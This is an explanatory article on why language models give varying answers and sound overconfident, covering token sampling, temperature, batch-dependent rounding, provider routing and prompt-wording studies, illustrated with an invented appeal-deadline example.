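# Why language models give different answers to the same question and sound too sure of them

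## How a model produces an answer, and four questions to ask of it

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as a user's question, and generates the words that come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products put a chat window in front of this program, so the generated text reads as a reply. The same question can get a different reply when someone asks it again, rewords it, adds a document, or returns after the company has updated the product. A poorly supported reply can also sound as sure as a well-supported one. Both behaviors result largely from how a model produces an answer and what the company running it can change.

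### One token at a time

Models process text as tokens, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes in its notice on model training as short chunks of text, often only a few characters long, such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model uses all the text it has received to compute a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats these steps on the longer text for each token in the answer.

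In an invented example, a tribunal gives people 21 days from the date on its decision letter to file an appeal. Until recently the period was 28 days. Someone with a letter dated 2 March asks a model for the deadline, which is 23 March under the current rule and would have been 30 March under the old one. The model has generated "The last day to file is", and a number has to follow. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that only three tokens are possible: "23" with a score of 2, "30" with a score of 1, and "16" with a score of 0.

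The formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then divides each result by their sum, 11.11. Just before this step, the software divides every score by the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. At 0.5 they become 4, 2 and 0, so the gaps between them double.

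| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| 30 | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 1.4, according to a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, tokens that would otherwise rarely appear start to compete with the most likely ones.

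Two separate runs would pick the same number 51% of the time at temperature 1 and 77% of the time at 0.5, so a lower temperature makes answers more repeatable. Its effect on accuracy depends on which token has the top score, because temperature never changes the order of the candidates. Here the right date has the top score, so lowering the temperature makes it more likely. If the old rule's date had the top score instead, halving the temperature would have raised the chance of the wrong answer from 66.5% to 86.7%.

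Some providers also exclude the least likely tokens before the draw. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this method, top-p sampling, in which the software keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. With a threshold of 0.9 at temperature 1, the software would keep "23" and "30", because their combined probability exceeds 0.9, and drop "16".

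Once the model has drawn "30", it computes every later token from text that includes that number. If the next sentence gives a reason for the date, it will most likely give a reason for 30 March, perhaps by citing a 28-day period that fits it. Two runs of the same question can therefore diverge at a single number and both produce coherent paragraphs. Many current models also generate working text, usually called thinking, before the answer. On Claude Fable 5.1, thinking is always on and the model sets the amount, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Thinking gives two runs more places to diverge, but also more room to correct a mistake before the answer begins.

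Users of the newest models often cannot change the temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as accepting no custom value. The Amazon Web Services product page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts. Even where a model accepts zero, Anthropic warns in its developer reference that results "will not be fully deterministic". One reason is that a server's arithmetic can shift slightly with the other requests it handles in the same batch.

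### Where the scores come from

The model computes the scores from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic divides training into two broad steps. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a huge body of text and learns to predict the next word from the words before it, "much like a sophisticated autocomplete feature". It keeps no database of that text and cannot consult it afterwards. A deadline in an answer is therefore a likely continuation, not something the model looked up, unless the text it received includes a document containing the rule.

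A model that has had only pre-training does not reliably answer questions. Another page in the University of New Mexico series shows what one such model, Ministral-3-8B-Base, generated from the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The model produced text laid out like a question-and-answer website, with a line naming the asker and a date in 2013, then a heading for the answers and the name of the person answering. Text like the prompt often appears on web pages of that kind.

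Post-training turns the model into an assistant. The model generates several responses to a prompt, human reviewers judge them on qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and the company uses the judgements to adjust the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, has a similar effect. Much of the directness of a chatbot's replies comes from this stage. Reviewers may well mark down a confident mistake when they spot one, but nothing in the procedure as Anthropic describes it links how confident a sentence sounds to the model's underlying probabilities.

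### What surrounds the question

The user's question is often a small part of what the model receives. It usually follows a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company or developer that the user does not normally see and may assign the model a role or a goal. The model also receives earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists stored memory, content from connected services, web search results and files as further material that can reach the model without the user typing it. All of this affects the scores. If the files include the tribunal's current rules, "23" should score well above the alternatives, while an outdated guide from a web search would raise the score of "30", even though the model is the same.

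The provider (the company that runs the model) can change four things even when the user's question stays the same: the weights, the hidden instructions, the routing that decides which model or server handles a request, and the serving software that runs the model and draws the tokens.

Providers offer models under two kinds of name so that customers can keep the weights fixed. A snapshot is a version, traditionally with a date in its name, that the provider commits to keeping unchanged. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. For example, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. A name without a date can also be a snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though its name has the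 same format as the older alias.

The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI updated chat-latest, its alias for the current ChatGPT model, four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names with every new release and promises two weeks' notice by email. A snapshot is more stable, but only for a limited time. OpenAI regularly retires older models, as its *Deprecations* sets out, and AWS guarantees Claude Fable 5.1 only until September 2027, a year after its launch.

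A snapshot doesn't keep everything constant either. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model name fixed but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests) and the sampling logic. When a model's behavior changes under the same name, the company considers such an update the most likely cause. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software encoded images for two models it had released three days earlier. Results on visual tasks improved under the same model names, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

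Routing, which determines the model or server that handles a request, can change an answer openly or by accident. When a safety classifier flags a request to a Claude Fable model in certain areas of biology or cybersecurity, the app usually reruns it on a less capable Opus model, shows a notice and labels the reply. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. In August 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic. Users whose requests had gone to the wrong server were likely to have their follow-up questions sent there too.

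### Four separate questions

When people call a model unreliable, they may have any of four questions in mind: whether the answer is repeatable, whether it is right, how sure the model is, and how sure it sounds.

Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in how consistent they are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the consistency of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose two agents have the same accuracy, each succeeding on half of their runs over ten tasks. The first always completes the same five tasks and always fails the other five, so p is 1 or 0 on every task and its consistency is 1. The second has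 an even chance on every task, so p is 0.5 throughout and its consistency is 0. Only the first agent is predictable enough for a manager to assign it just the tasks it can do.

The measure has two limits for questions of fact. It records only success or failure, so a model that gave ten different wrong deadlines would score a perfect 1. It also isn't fully independent of raw capability, although Rabanser and colleagues describe reliability that way, because an agent that succeeds on every run is necessarily consistent. Below that level, the two can improve at different rates. Across the 15 models in the study, gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats whether a system's confidence matches its success as a separate matter, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the scheme, phrases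 as a question: "When the system is confident, is it correct".

"Confident" can describe how sure the model is or how sure it sounds. The first can mean something measurable inside the model, such as token confidence, the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. The second depends on wording, such as "the deadline is" versus "the deadline is probably". Readers see only the wording, and outsiders often cannot measure the model's internal confidence. For example, OpenAI does not return token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra. Even when these probabilities are available, they need careful interpretation because they change with temperature. The same scores gave "23" a probability of 66.5% at one temperature and 86.7% at another, although the evidence for the date had not changed. Calibration concerns whether either kind of confidence matches accuracy.

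Suppose now that the person with the tribunal letter asks for the deadline ten times.

A stable and right model gives 23 March every time, with nearly all the probability on that date. Its flat tone does no harm.

A model that is stable but wrong gives 30 March every time. Most of the text it learned from may predate the change in the rule, so the old date gets by far the highest score. The model's answer is repeatable, its token confidence is high, and it sounds sure. If the user asks again, the model gives the same date and, very likely, some reassurance. A user who relies on that date files the appeal a week late.

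With the scores from the table and a temperature of 1, ten runs would produce about seven replies with 23 March, two with 30 March and one with 16 March. If the model is unstable and hedged, each reply also mentions that the filing period has changed and that the tribunal's office can confirm the date, so the person has a reason to check whichever date they get.

An unstable and sure model gives the same split of seven, two and one, but states each date without qualification. About one person in four who asks once will read that the deadline is 30 March, with no hint that most other runs would have given an earlier date. One in eleven will read 16 March and lose only a week of preparation.

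Most people ask only once, and to them three of these four models look alike, because each gives a single firm sentence with a date in it. Asking a second time would reveal the unstable model only about half the time, since two runs agree 51% of the time at these scores. The model that is stable and wrong can't be caught by repeating the question, only by checking its answer against the tribunal's rules.

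Variation is a fault here because the question has one right answer. A model that returned the same text every time would be a poor choice for someone who wants ten names for a newsletter or a second draft of a difficult letter. Anthropic recommends temperatures near 1 for creative work and near 0 for analysis and multiple choice, where the setting is available. One of Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measures is whether an agent takes the same path to its result each time. They allow users to leave it out of the consistency score for open-ended creative work, but value it highly where an auditor has to retrace the steps. The same reply can vary in both acceptable and unacceptable ways. "You have until 23 March" and "The last day to file is 23 March" differ in nearly every word, but they give the same date, so the difference wouldn't matter to someone filing an appeal. If the same person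 asked which ground of appeal to lead with, two runs might give different but defensible answers, so the difference alone would not show that either was wrong.

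## Different answers when nothing has been changed

Repeat-run variation is the difference between answers when the model, its settings and the full input stay the same. For example, the person with the tribunal letter sends the same question to the same model twice and gets two different dates. This variation has three possible sources. The software may draw tokens at random by design. Rounding in the server's arithmetic may change which token has the top score, even at temperature zero. The provider may also change how it runs the model, for instance by moving it to different hardware.

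Random draws are the easiest source of variation to control. Software generates them with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. In SGLang, an open-source program for running models, a developer can attach a seed to each request. With deterministic mode on, repeating a request with the same seed always produces the same text, while changing the seed produces different text, so answers can vary and still be repeatable.

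Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but many of the newest models reject the setting with an error. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it, according to the company's documentation, so developers get no error to warn them that the draws are still random. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, confirmed that the setting is ignored by sending DeepSeek's R1 the same prompt twice at temperature zero. Both final answers gave the same correct value, but the working differed token by token.

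### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the result of almost every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right. It first gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same happens at the next two steps, so the total is 100. If the machine adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 100 and the second 0.8, and their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101. The exact total is 101.2. Real hardware keeps more digits, but each token score depends on a vast number of such additions.

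The order of addition therefore matters. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He rejects the usual explanation that parallel hardware changes this order. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, divides work among many cores. If each core added its part to the total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which core was fastest. Some GPU operations do work that way, but a model generating text normally uses none of them, because programmers have found efficient ways to combine the cores' results in a fixed order. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result every time, down to the last bit.

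The real cause is the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to make full use of the chip. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a server that has two processors and must add up four numbers for each request. When only one request is waiting, the software splits the sum between the processors to keep both busy, and they add the numbers in pairs. When four requests are waiting, each processor takes whole requests and adds each one's numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the sum for the same request would be 101 on the quiet server and 100 on the busy one.

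Each result is repeatable as long as the batch is the same. But the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can't see or control. An operation is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the rest of the batch, and most standard operations are not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab expects the problem not only on GPUs but on any hardware whose software adapts to the batch in this way.

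Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that the grouping can also change when a server reuses stored work from an earlier request that began with the same text, or processes a long prompt in several pieces. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that the grouping also depends on how many GPUs share the model, which a provider can change without changing the weights.

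Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. In the tribunal example, "23" had a score of 2 and "30" a score of 1, a gap too large for an error in the last few digits to close. If the scores were 1.5001 and 1.5000, such an error could reverse their order. At temperature zero, the software would then pick "30" in some batches and "23" in others, and the model would generate the rest of the answer from a different text.

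### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the runs began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 runs gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

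At temperature zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token instead of choosing tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the split does not show that the model was 99% sure of "Queens". For rounding alone to change which token scored highest, the two continuations must have had nearly equal scores. Most of the variety came later. No text appeared more than 78 times, so the 992 runs that agreed on "Queens" must have separated repeatedly over the next 900 tokens.

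The team then replaced the operations that add up long lists of numbers. The new versions are batch-invariant, meaning they add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical, which is strong evidence for the batch explanation. The new versions were slower because the software could no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. In a separate test with a much smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

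Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true. A program that compares texts character by character would count two answers, but either one tells a reader where Feynman was born. Thinking Machines Lab reported 80 distinct texts without saying whether any of them disagreed about a fact. Its experiment therefore shows how easily wording varies at temperature zero, but not how often the answer itself changes.

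### How often the answer itself changes

When questions have a single checkable answer, researchers can count changes in the text separately from changes in the final answer. Xin and colleagues ran two open-weight models at temperature zero on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math problems, and changed only how many requests the server handled at once, from eight to 64 to all of them. With the standard software, the text changed on 790 problems (about 60%) for Qwen3-30B and 484 (about 37%) for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%).

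Overall accuracy barely changed. Qwen3-30B scored between 93.7% and 94.0% at the three loads, because about as many of its answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Results can vary much more when a model has to write working software. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development tasks, includes two sets of runs that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. But on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one model's first attempt passed in one set and failed in the other, although the temperature was zero. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%. Rounding may account for only part of these differences, because the figures include the effects of anything else that differed between the two sets of runs.

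Length probably explains some of the gap between the math problems and the coding tasks. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, the variation that remains at temperature zero is limited to the few items on which a model is "nearly torn between two options". A program of several thousand tokens can easily contain many such close choices, whereas a short answer may contain none. *M-GATE* adds that in reasoning models an early divergence can grow over a long chain of thought.

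Some variation in code doesn't matter, though. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), three Claude models at temperature zero produced between three and ten distinct files in 50 runs of the same task. The files differed in variable names, spacing and comment wording. These differences didn't affect what the experiment measured, which was whether the model had produced the test code.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, looked only at wording. Nicholson sent everyday prompts, such as a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden, 20 or 30 times each to GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local GPU. The main measure was the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs.

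| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Prompt slightly reworded, temperature 0 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The figures in the middle row mix repeat-run variation with prompt sensitivity, because the input itself changed.

A score of 0.24 over 30 runs means that GPT-4o mini produced about seven distinct texts, not that it gives a different output about a quarter of the time, as Nicholson takes it to mean. If one text appeared 24 times and the other six once each, two runs picked at random would differ 37% of the time. If the seven texts were spread as evenly as possible, two runs would differ 89% of the time. The measure also tends to fall as the number of runs grows. The Feynman experiment would score 0.08, slightly better than the local Llama model, even though two of its runs picked at random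 would match less than 8% of the time.

The Llama result is also hard to explain by batching. That model handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, so each prompt should have produced the same text every time and scored 0.03 or 0.05, depending on the number of runs. Nicholson does not trace the cause. The server may have reused stored work from an earlier run of the same prompt, which can change how the sums are grouped even without other users, but that is a guess.

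### Does the time of day matter?

Rounding is no particular reason to expect worse answers when a server is busy. But a provider could save computing power at peak hours in ways that lower quality, such as sending some requests to a compressed copy of the model. If providers did this, answer quality might vary with the time of day and the day of the week.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such a rhythm. They gave one snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, at temperature 1, making 6,930 queries in all. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, lists four statements about batteries and light bulbs, one of which is correct. The model earned a quarter of the marks for each statement it classified correctly. Its average score was 0.632 out of 1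 and showed no upward or downward trend over the three months.

Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten scores and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths. Six waves were statistically significant, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages. At their combined extremes, they moved the score by 0.139, about 14% of the scale. No wave had a period of exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which should produce waves of 21 and 28 hours. They found waves of 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

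The published numbers give reason to doubt that the rhythm is real. The analysis tests about 88 frequencies, each at the 5% level, and the paper mentions no correction for running so many tests. About four would pass by chance, so six passing is not surprising.

The spread of the scores also suggests that a daily or weekly rhythm explains very little of the variation. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so even if the model had behaved identically throughout, random sampling alone would have given averages of ten scores a variance of about 0.260² ÷ 10, or 0.0068. The paper's figures for the six waves add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069, and random sampling predicts nearly all of it. The 20.3% can still arise because random noise contains some of every frequency, and the calculation counts all variation at the six chosen frequencies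 as part of the rhythm.

Even if the rhythm is real, the study covers only one model and one question, and server load is an untested explanation. Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge these limits and suggest repeating the test on a local model whose server nobody else is using. In the math tests by Xin and colleagues, heavy load on their own servers did not noticeably lower accuracy, but a commercial provider might take shortcuts that those servers did not. Tschisgale and Wulff also advise researchers to spread queries evenly over at least a full week, which is a reasonable precaution anyway because a temporary fault could affect results collected in a single afternoon.

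### What repeatable output costs

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can get repeatable output if it accepts slower service. SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running such models, offer this as an option that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as a beta feature and lists the models on which it has been verified.

Estimates of how much deterministic modes slow a server vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the improved Thinking Machines version. Zhao and colleagues later measured losses of up to 74% in the amount of text a server could generate per second. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed repeatable output, the server had to use the slower operations for all 11, and its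 total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why companies use deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification.

Two designs from the second half of 2026 recover much of the speed. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast operations and control the batch. Their server processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size while it generates the answers. In one example, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with the standard operations, 32.6 with this method and 88.4 with batch-invariant operations. Xin and colleagues let the batch vary but fix the few values that the software uses to choose among operations. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Neither design guarantees the same output on different hardware or after a software change.

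Much of the interest in this work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive. If the generating software and the training software round differently, the training can fail. When Xin and colleagues trained a model with the standard software, its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 in one run, while the run with matching arithmetic stayed stable. Repeatable output also lets an outside auditor with the same setup rerun a request and check that the result matches exactly.

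Customers of hosted models get weaker assurances. OpenAI has marked its seed setting as deprecated and warns on its reference page that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It also provides a system fingerprint, a code that lets customers see when the serving setup has changed. OpenAI expects to update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, separately from any suspected silent updates to the models. Even when seeds and fingerprints match, some variability can remain, which Microsoft, which offers OpenAI models through its Azure service, calls "not uncommon". Cohere, another provider, still supports a seed but warns that updates to its models may invalidate it.

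### Repeatable and wrong

None of these methods reliably makes an answer more likely to be right, though temperature zero often helps a little. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them. Changing the temperature rarely changed a model's accuracy by more than three percentage points, whereas in the tests with shorter documents, accuracy differed by more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

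Temperature zero can also give a misleading picture of what a model knows. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another. At temperature 1 it would average 50% over many runs. At temperature zero it would still average 50%, but it would always get the first right and the second wrong, so it would seem to know one answer and not the other when it was unsure of both. In other cases the average can change too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a calculation in which moving the same model from temperature 1 to zero raises its expected score from two thirds to three quarters.

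Consistent results can be mistaken for good ones even when the server is not deterministic. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on questions about a method of managing software projects and found that accuracy varied by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs. The paper warns against treating this low variability as correctness. On a fully deterministic server, even a strict measure such as pass^k, which requires all k attempts to be right, gives no more information than a single attempt, because the same input always produces the same answer.

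For the person with the tribunal letter, a deterministic server would remove one of the few warning signs. If the model's scores for 23 March and 30 March were almost equal, an ordinary server might occasionally switch from one date to the other and prompt the person to check. A deterministic server would return the same date every time, even if it was wrong.

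## Different answers when the wording or the context changes

People rarely send a model the same text twice. Someone who doubts a reply usually rewords the question, adds a detail or disputes the answer. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the answer caused by rewording or reformatting a request without changing its meaning. Context dependence is a change caused by other text in the model's input, such as earlier messages, documents or hidden instructions.

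Users often want a model's answer to depend on the context. If someone attaches a tribunal's current rules, for example, the model should give the deadline in those rules rather than the old one. To tell whether a changed answer is a fault, we can ask whether a competent person given both inputs would be justified in answering them differently.

A clerk who is asked "What is the last day to file?" and then "What is the final date for filing?" should give the same date both times. The clerk should also pick that date from a list of three in any order, unless an option such as "both of the above" depends on its position. A relevant new fact can change the answer. If the tribunal has sent a corrected decision letter dated 9 March, the 21 days run from then and the deadline becomes 30 March. A paragraph about poor parking at the tribunal should not affect the answer. A person who says "I think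 you're wrong" without giving a reason has supplied a little evidence, perhaps enough for the clerk to check the rule again, but rarely enough to justify the opposite answer.

The test can be harder to apply than in these examples. "What is the last day to post my appeal?" may have a different answer because post takes time to arrive, even though the change looks like a synonym swap. We also have to account for differences that arise by chance. With the scores from the earlier example and a temperature of 1, two runs on identical input give different dates 49% of the time, so we would learn almost nothing about the effect of the wording by trying two wordings once each.

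### Rewording the question

In an early study, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that trivial changes of format could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked at natural rewordings and followed individual questions as well as averages. They took questions from four public test sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for facts and GSM8K and MATH-500 for math. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times by reordering clauses, swapping words or changing the tone, for example to polite or casual. Thirteen models then answered every version at temperature zero.

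A paraphrase that changed the question's meaning would make a reliable model look unstable, so the team filtered the candidates. They first removed any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because it would hardly test anything. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the meaning was the same, and a separate program to check that each version implied the other. Five people compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

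Average accuracy typically moved by less than five points. Individual answers moved much more, as some of the results show:

| Model and test | Right in original wording | Right in most wordings | Right in every wording | Right answers lost | Other answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 25.0% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 16.3% | 7.6% | 31.9% | 3.6% |
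| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 70.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% |

"Lost" is the share of originally right answers that were no longer right in most wordings, and "gained" is the share of the other answers that became right. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, these rates mean about 45 of 1,040 questions went from right to not right and about 46 went the other way. Accuracy rose by only a tenth of a percentage point, even though the result changed on roughly one question in eleven.

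GPT-4o's result on SimpleQA changed for 19.1% of questions when the wording changed. The published rates imply that about half of these changes were between a wrong answer and declining to answer. One user would have read a false statement, while another who worded the same question differently would have read that the model didn't know.

The math results need more caution. On GSM8K, every model, weak or strong, lost three to seven points on average across the paraphrases. Faulty paraphrases, such as ones that dropped a number, would cause a similar loss in every model, and the human reviewers disagreed with the filter on 7.6% of GSM8K pairs. Each question had about eight paraphrases, so even a small share of faulty ones would spoil at least one wording of many questions. This may explain much of GPT-4.1's fall from 94% to 70% when it had to be right on every wording.

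Faghih and colleagues checked this by also requiring GPT-5 to agree that the meaning was the same, and concluded that the pattern held. It did for weaker models. GPT-3.5's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer on about 13% of questions with or without this requirement. But the figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. These lower rates are close to the 1.2% to 2.5% of GSM8K answers that changed in Xin and colleagues' tests when only the server's load varied. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it suggests that wording has little if any effect on the stronger models' answers to school math questions.

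The factual results are more reliable, because the reviewers rejected few of those paraphrases and a single faulty one seldom changes the majority answer. GPT-4.1's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer on 13.9% of SimpleQA questions and 9.1% of TruthfulQA questions.

Thinking before answering helped on some tests but not on others. With thinking on, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 changed its result on 9.5% of TruthfulQA questions, down from 13.7% without it, but on 20.5% of SimpleQA questions, up from 15.0%. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model probably can't use reasoning to work out a fact it never reliably learned.

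Faghih and colleagues argue that a model that answers a question correctly in at least one wording has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it, because it is very unlikely to have guessed the answer from thousands of possibilities. This argument is reasonable if the model has no idea what the answer is. But a model that has narrowed the answer to two candidates, such as a 21-day and a 28-day rule, and picks between them at random for each wording would get at least one of nine wordings right 99.8% of the time.

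The team also had models write their own paraphrases before answering a subset of SimpleQA, and six of seven got more questions right. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often, which would leave most people worse off.

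Translating a question changes its wording more drastically, but the facts of climate science are the same in every language. UNESCO and University College London presented a report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. They tested up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to allAfrica (2026). Only five of the models were tested in all 13, according to *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Accuracy was above 88% in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, 83.6% in Bengali and Hindi, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same throughout, at least about one in ten were answered correctly in English and incorrectly in Swahili.

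### Whether the scoring is to blame

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. Many tests look for an exact string or compare the probabilities of the answer letters. If a new format leads a model to give the text of an option instead of its letter, a program that looks only for the letter marks a right answer wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, accuracy varied much less across templates, and the ranking of the models was more consistent.

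This objection mostly doesn't apply to Faghih and colleagues' results on factual questions. Their models answered in free text, and four of the 13 also graded the replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three of the four graders, including both OpenAI models, agreed on it. For math, the scoring treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. A correct answer in unusual words should therefore still have been marked correct. However, the graders were old or small models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters. Inconsistent grading would make the tested model look inconsistent, and requiring agreement reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

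The two papers also conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues focused mainly on benchmark scores and rankings, and in *Same Question, Different Answers* the average scores barely moved either. A test with one wording per question is usually enough to choose between two models if their scores differ by more than a few points, but the answer to a single factual question may still change when the question is reworded.

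### Dividing the variation between prompt, model and chance

Running several models on several prompts, many times each, lets researchers estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. The usual method treats each score as the sum of the overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the prompt, an effect of that particular pairing, and whatever differs between repeats. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, then splits into parts for the model, the prompt, the pairing, and the repeats.

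Suppose one model averages 3.0 with a plain prompt and 3.4 with a better one, and another averages 3.6 and 4.0. The overall average is 3.5. The two models' averages are 0.3 above and below it, and the two prompts' averages are 0.2 above and below it, which gives variances of 0.09 and 0.04. If repeats of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3, chance adds another 0.09, for a total of 0.22. The models and chance each account for 41% of that total, and the prompts for 18%. These shares are relative, so if the models had been twice as far apart, the prompts' share would have dropped to 8%, even though the better prompt would still have raised each model's average by 0.4.

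Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a standard creativity test in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. An automated system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the team counted the ideas in each reply.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
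|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance (repeats) | 10.6% | 33.7% |

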